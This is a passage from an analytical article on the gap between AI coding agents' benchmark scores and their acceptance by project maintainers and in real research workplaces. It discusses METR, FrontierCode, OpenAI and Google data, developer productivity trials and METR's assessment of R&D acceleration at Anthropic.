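Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

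In the published counts, the five models passed the tests on an average of about 56% of the problems, and maintainers would have accepted their work on about 21%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to make this adjustment gives about 31%, which narrows the gap to about 25 points. METR's own calculation puts it at 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

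The 68% acceptance rate for human work is based on only 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across the 54% to 80% range, the adjusted gap would still be 17 to 30 points.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the differences may reflect the reviewers' standards as much as the projects.

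The Decoder, a technology news site, went too far when it reported that about half of the passing solutions would "never" get merged. The maintainers were asking for corrections, and the agents had no chance to make them.

### From 50 minutes to eight

METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons, using the SWE-bench authors' estimates of how long each problem would take a person:

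| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates the overstatement at roughly seven times. It considers the large difference in level the most reliable result of this analysis, but the individual horizons are uncertain. SWE-bench gives human times only as broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and most of its problems are of similar length. A two-minute horizon is therefore an extrapolation to tasks shorter than nearly all those in the benchmark.

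The horizons in the maintainers' column may also be too short. METR appears to have fitted these curves to the unadjusted decisions, and maintainers accepted even finished human work only 68% of the time. If the horizon were set at half the human rate, 34%, instead of 50%, a slope of 0.6 would lengthen Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 8 minutes to about 17. The tests would then overstate it by a factor of three.

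Dividing the 27-hour software horizons of late 2026 by seven would be a mistake, because the ratio varies a lot between models even within the table, and it comes from small repairs by models that are now more than a year old. If a sevenfold reduction did apply equally to every model, it would equal 2.8 doublings. At METR's measured doubling times of 89 to 207 days, agents would then reach any given horizon 8 to 19 months later by a maintainer's standard than by an automated one.

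Nobody knows yet whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is closing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is only weakly significant and mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

### Disagreement, style and a single attempt

Fussy reviewing can't explain most of the gap. Reviewers rejected a third of the human changes but rated the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of those rejections must have been over details. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, under which a change passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the AI models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests.

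Many objections were about quality rather than function, for example that the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because some changes that had passed the tests didn't fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke another part of the program.

The mix of objections shifted as models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's work hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but poor code quality was now the most serious problem in much of the work that would previously have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which helps explain why its time horizon fell so far when maintainers judged its work. AI developers can evidently improve code quality as well as correctness, even if the gains in quality come later.

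Code quality matters more for some projects than others. A library with hundreds of contributors needs consistent documentation and formatting because strangers will have to maintain the code for years, but someone who wants a script to rename holiday photos can do without them. METR also says these standards may change as agents write and review more code, though it thinks clear documentation and good tests will probably remain useful as projects grow.

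Each agent had only one attempt, which is the strongest reason not to treat the results as a limit on what agents can do. Human developers usually submit a change, read the maintainer's comments and revise it. The 47 human changes were the final versions from that process, so comparing them with an agent's first submission favours the humans. METR says it isn't comparing the two under equal conditions. An agent that received the same comments might fix the faults within minutes, but the maintainer would still have to find them.

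METR also thinks better instructions would probably remove many of the faults. A project could write down its conventions once and give them to the agent with every task, which would take little effort. In the 2025 study, the researchers had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly about testing and version control, yet 14 of the 15 changes still had too few tests. This is only a small reason for caution, because the agent was an early-2025 model in a simple scaffold, and current agents may well follow such instructions better.

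Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change) to check a specific solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR checked 31 failed AI changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution wrongly rejected for only one problem (3.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR corrected for the 3.7% and got similar results.

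### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a benchmark

Having maintainers read every change is too slow and expensive to be practical for ranking dozens of models. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to avoid this by having maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built them from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

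The maintainers defined "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a change, and less important criteria. Tests, written grading rules and other checking programs then apply these criteria to each solution. Any solution with a blocker gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score. Lu and colleagues report that bad solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

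Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the user didn't state but that an agent could work out from the request and the code. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough agent fixes both, but a test written only for the reported bug would also pass an agent that fixed only that one.

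Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features to leave out, how the checking program will compare the results, and that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast. The task is very hard, but the agent never has to guess what the user wants.

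The stricter version separated models that had looked similar before:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Gemini 4 Argon was seven points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and is 19 points behind on the new one. Cognition changed the task size, the choice of projects and the grading together, so it is unclear from the scores which change was hardest for the weaker models.

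In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its own comparison. This is an average score, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. The share without blockers must be at least as high, because a change with a blocker scores zero and no change can score more than 100%. If the changes without blockers earned 90% of the credit on average, for instance, about 55% of Fable 5.2's changes would have no blockers.

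FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one real projects apply, since maintainers have already accepted some work that would lose marks on it. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original developer had overlooked. In one task, an agent checking the benchmark found a security hole in the merged code.

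Cognition has a commercial interest in the result. It argues that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved". A benchmark on which the best models score below 50% supports that argument and may help sell tools built around those models. The maintainers' role in writing the criteria reduces this concern, but Cognition still chose the tasks and the weights.

FrontierCode also can't replace the METR studies, because it doesn't report how the same solutions would have scored on ordinary tests alone. Once a company has turned a maintainer's preferences into rules that software can apply, other companies can train models on similar rules. Scores could then rise faster than maintainers' satisfaction, as may have happened on older benchmarks for the same reason.

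### Work without a pass mark

Some work, such as the AI evaluations that models designed for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, has no automated tests to pass. METR builds evaluations itself, so its staff were judging whether they could use the designs, much as a maintainer judges whether to merge code. Newsroom America reported that they found none useful, but another summary of the results uses the phrase "borderline-useful", so the best designs may have fallen only a little short.

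Asking whether an evaluation is useful to METR is a stricter test than asking whether its design is competent. A clear and workable evaluation can still be of no use to METR, perhaps because it measures something METR already measures. The models here also had to find a problem worth solving, whereas a maintainer starts with one that the project wants solved.

The November task of scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people, includes the human comparison that the evaluation designs lack. METR had used similar material in September, when one of the five tasks in its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). If the November task also came with ratings, a program could compare the models' scores with them. Models could then be trained to judge arguments in much the same way as they are trained to code,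 although they might learn the raters' tastes along with their judgment.

Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

The newest models have the same problem in at least one workplace. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. Work below that standard may still be a helpful draft, depending on how long someone at Epoch AI would need to fix it.

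## Results from real workplaces

Epoch AI's trial covered one small organisation. The companies that build the leading models can study agents at work on a much larger scale, because their researchers now assign tasks to agents all day. The researchers needed the results of this work, and nobody wrote the tasks as tests.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on November 18, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

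| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks came from researchers' everyday use of coding agents, and the company's data covered most of that use. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

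The times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also raise the success rate. It is easy to check whether an agent made a program faster, but much harder to judge whether it chose the right experiment to run next. The tasks that remain in the data are real, but they may lean towards work that is easy to check.

The unaided rate leaves out tasks that agents completed with some help. According to OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that more than 70% of such tasks succeeded with or without help. Agents probably needed less help by then, so the real total is likely lower. A researcher who answers a question or two and gets most of a day's work in return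 still saves a lot of time.

Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

With differences this large, the average can rise simply because people delegate different work. If a team moved a fifth of its delegated tasks from inference code to monitoring, its success rate would rise by about 11 percentage points even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August. The Rundown AI also says that either stronger models or better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise in the November figures.

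Agents contributed much less to deciding what to research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced between January and August. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

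The researchers evidently still find agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends all night on a wrong approach adds as much to them as one that succeeds.

### How Naam gets a gap of 33 to 41 times

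Google has published similar data on its own staff in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon (updated October 13). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some components of AI research but was not significantly accelerating the whole process.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google. Naam argued that extrapolations from the chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

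To get the extrapolated horizons, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Models with higher index scores also tend to have longer horizons on METR's suite, so the index can be used to predict a horizon for a model that METR hasn't measured. Naam divided the prediction for each company's models by the horizon that the company's own data implied. Working backwards from the published ratios gives the approximate values:

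| Company | 80% horizon at work | 80% horizon predicted from the index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 minutes | 6.6 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | 6.2 hours | 41 |

OpenAI's October success rates allow a rough check on the 12 minutes. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, they are one doubling apart, and the slope of METR's curve is the difference between their log odds:

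β = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.46.

The curve then crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's figure, but both are extrapolations if they are based on tasks of two hours or more.

Nobody knows how the agents do on 12-minute tasks, but they fall well short on longer ones. According to the index, OpenAI's models should succeed at 80% of tasks that take 6.6 hours, but in October they completed only 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours.

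The ratio also depends on the 80% success threshold. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% ones, so the matching prediction at 50% success would be 26 to 40 hours, which is 12 to 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. A company may care more about the 80% figure, since unreliable work takes time to check and repair, but the 50% figure needs less extrapolation.

### Objections to the ratios

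Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may predict time horizons poorly, because the link between the two comes from older models and may not hold for newer ones.

Some evidence suggests that the index overestimates the horizons of the very best models. Naam also used it to estimate the horizon of the leading model from any company on September 1 and got 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success. The 80% horizon of such a model would normally be between 4.5 and 7 hours. Using those values would cut the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 22 and 34, so 133 is probably much too high. The ratio of 33 is about what METR's measurements would give.

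METR's measurements could be wrong too. An error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would by itself put the true ratio for OpenAI anywhere between 14 and 76.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. A lead could explain part of the 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with the work of agents at OpenAI and Google. It can't explain the 33 and 41, which compare each company's agents with predictions for its own models. Anthropic's agents might still lose less of their ability in real work than the others do, but only internal data could show that.

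The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to fix a training method that can never work. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, but nobody can do that for the requests people make during a day at the office.

Impossible tasks matter a great deal at an 80% standard. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, no agent can ever get above 80%, however good it is. The table shows what happens to the rough calculation if the same share of tasks was impossible in both months and both groups:

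| Share of tasks that nobody could do | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Predicted 6.6 hours divided by the October horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 15 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 9 |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 5 |

The top row gives 24 and not 33 because the rough calculation puts OpenAI's horizon at 16 minutes instead of 12.

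Naam argues that the gap is growing quickly because OpenAI's 80% horizon has barely risen, but the table shows that the size of this rise depends on how many tasks are assumed to be impossible. Between March and October, the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter if no tasks were impossible, but more than doubled if 20% were. Even if every task was possible, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's suite.

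Impossible tasks can't account for the whole shortfall. Agents that succeed at 80% of feasible tasks would complete 35% of all tasks only if 56% were impossible. It would help to know how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at similar tasks. Their rate may well be far below 100%, as the human rate was when maintainers reviewed human code for METR.

The two sets of human times may also be for different kinds of people. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates for research tasks may assume somebody who knows the company's code. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates do assume an insider, adjusting for a difference that large would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to roughly between two and seven. The estimates may not assume an insider, but this could easily matter more than any of the three objections on Naam's list.

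Most likely, agents do much worse on real research tasks than their benchmark scores predict, and Naam's ratio of 33 is a poor guide to how much worse. This gap is separate from the 40 to 100 times estimate for visual computer use. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which work mainly with text, so Naam's ratio compares tidy text-based tasks with messy ones. Multiplying the two ratios would not reliably estimate how agents do on real office work through a screen, because some of the same difficulties, such as unclear goals and long sequences of steps, may contribute to both.

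### METR's trials with developers

OpenAI's data can't show how much time agents save. Researchers choose what to delegate, and nobody knows how long the same tasks would have taken them without AI. A randomised trial can measure the time saved, because chance decides when people may use AI.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was speeding them up, as Bowley points out in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

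This result is now out of date, since the agents of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the average slowdown at 10 to 20% and the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79%. The effects varied so much that the data were compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups, so even at the time, the result didn't show that AI slowed everyone down.

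The finding about the developers' beliefs has held up better. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That shows how much they value the agents, but the developers in METR's trial were also confident, and they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

METR began another trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Bowley criticises posts that present the 18% as a new finding, because METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how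 much AI's effect has grown.

The trouble was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back certain tasks. In surveys, 30 to 50% of the developers admitted to holding back tasks. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight would each take two hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the other two would each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before METR assigns them.

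METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the benefit of AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while they waited.

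Cutting a 20-hour job to 2 hours isn't necessarily worth 18 hours to a developer, though, because without AI they might never have started it. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. In one of its examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that might have taken a long time to build by hand, but that the researcher might not have missed much. The survey didn't require finding people willing to work without AI, but it relies on what workers believe about their own output.

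METR has considered giving every developer the same fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks but make the trial much less realistic. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect an effect. Both designs would also take months, and the tools would keep changing in that time. METR published the results of its second trial half a year after the trial started, and by then it believed that developers were getting more out of AI than its early-2025 estimates suggested.

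### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to determine whether AI speeds up a whole company's research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

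METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

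The trend's shape is also open to interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that one pattern fitted the data quite well, with a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived and then growth at 1.63 times the old rate. If that is right, part of the acceleration was a single jump that may not repeat.

METR studied a real workplace but measured the company's output with benchmark scores. An Associated Press story on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding is narrower than that. If progress on well-specified tasks doesn't carry over to messier ones, as the OpenAI data suggest, the models' usefulness at work may have grown less than the index.

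METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI raised the rate of improvement by a factor of about 1.7, and other changes accounted for the rest of the acceleration. This guess is the weakest part of the assessment, because METR couldn't compare Anthropic with a version of the company without AI.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. These shares are weighted by the time the work would take a human. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the measure. Because the measure allows for supervision, it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

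Agents could double the speed of a project without working alone for days. If they did half of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take half as long. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to take over 90% of the work, including the parts they are worst at. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the assessment as finding no clear bottlenecks and says that, by naive extrapolation, AI that fully improves itself is less than a year away. That extrapolation looks less reliable given Naam's data, which show that agents still fail most longer research tasks when nobody helps them.

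Readers can't settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it aimed to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

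Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research differed in an important way. In August, it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
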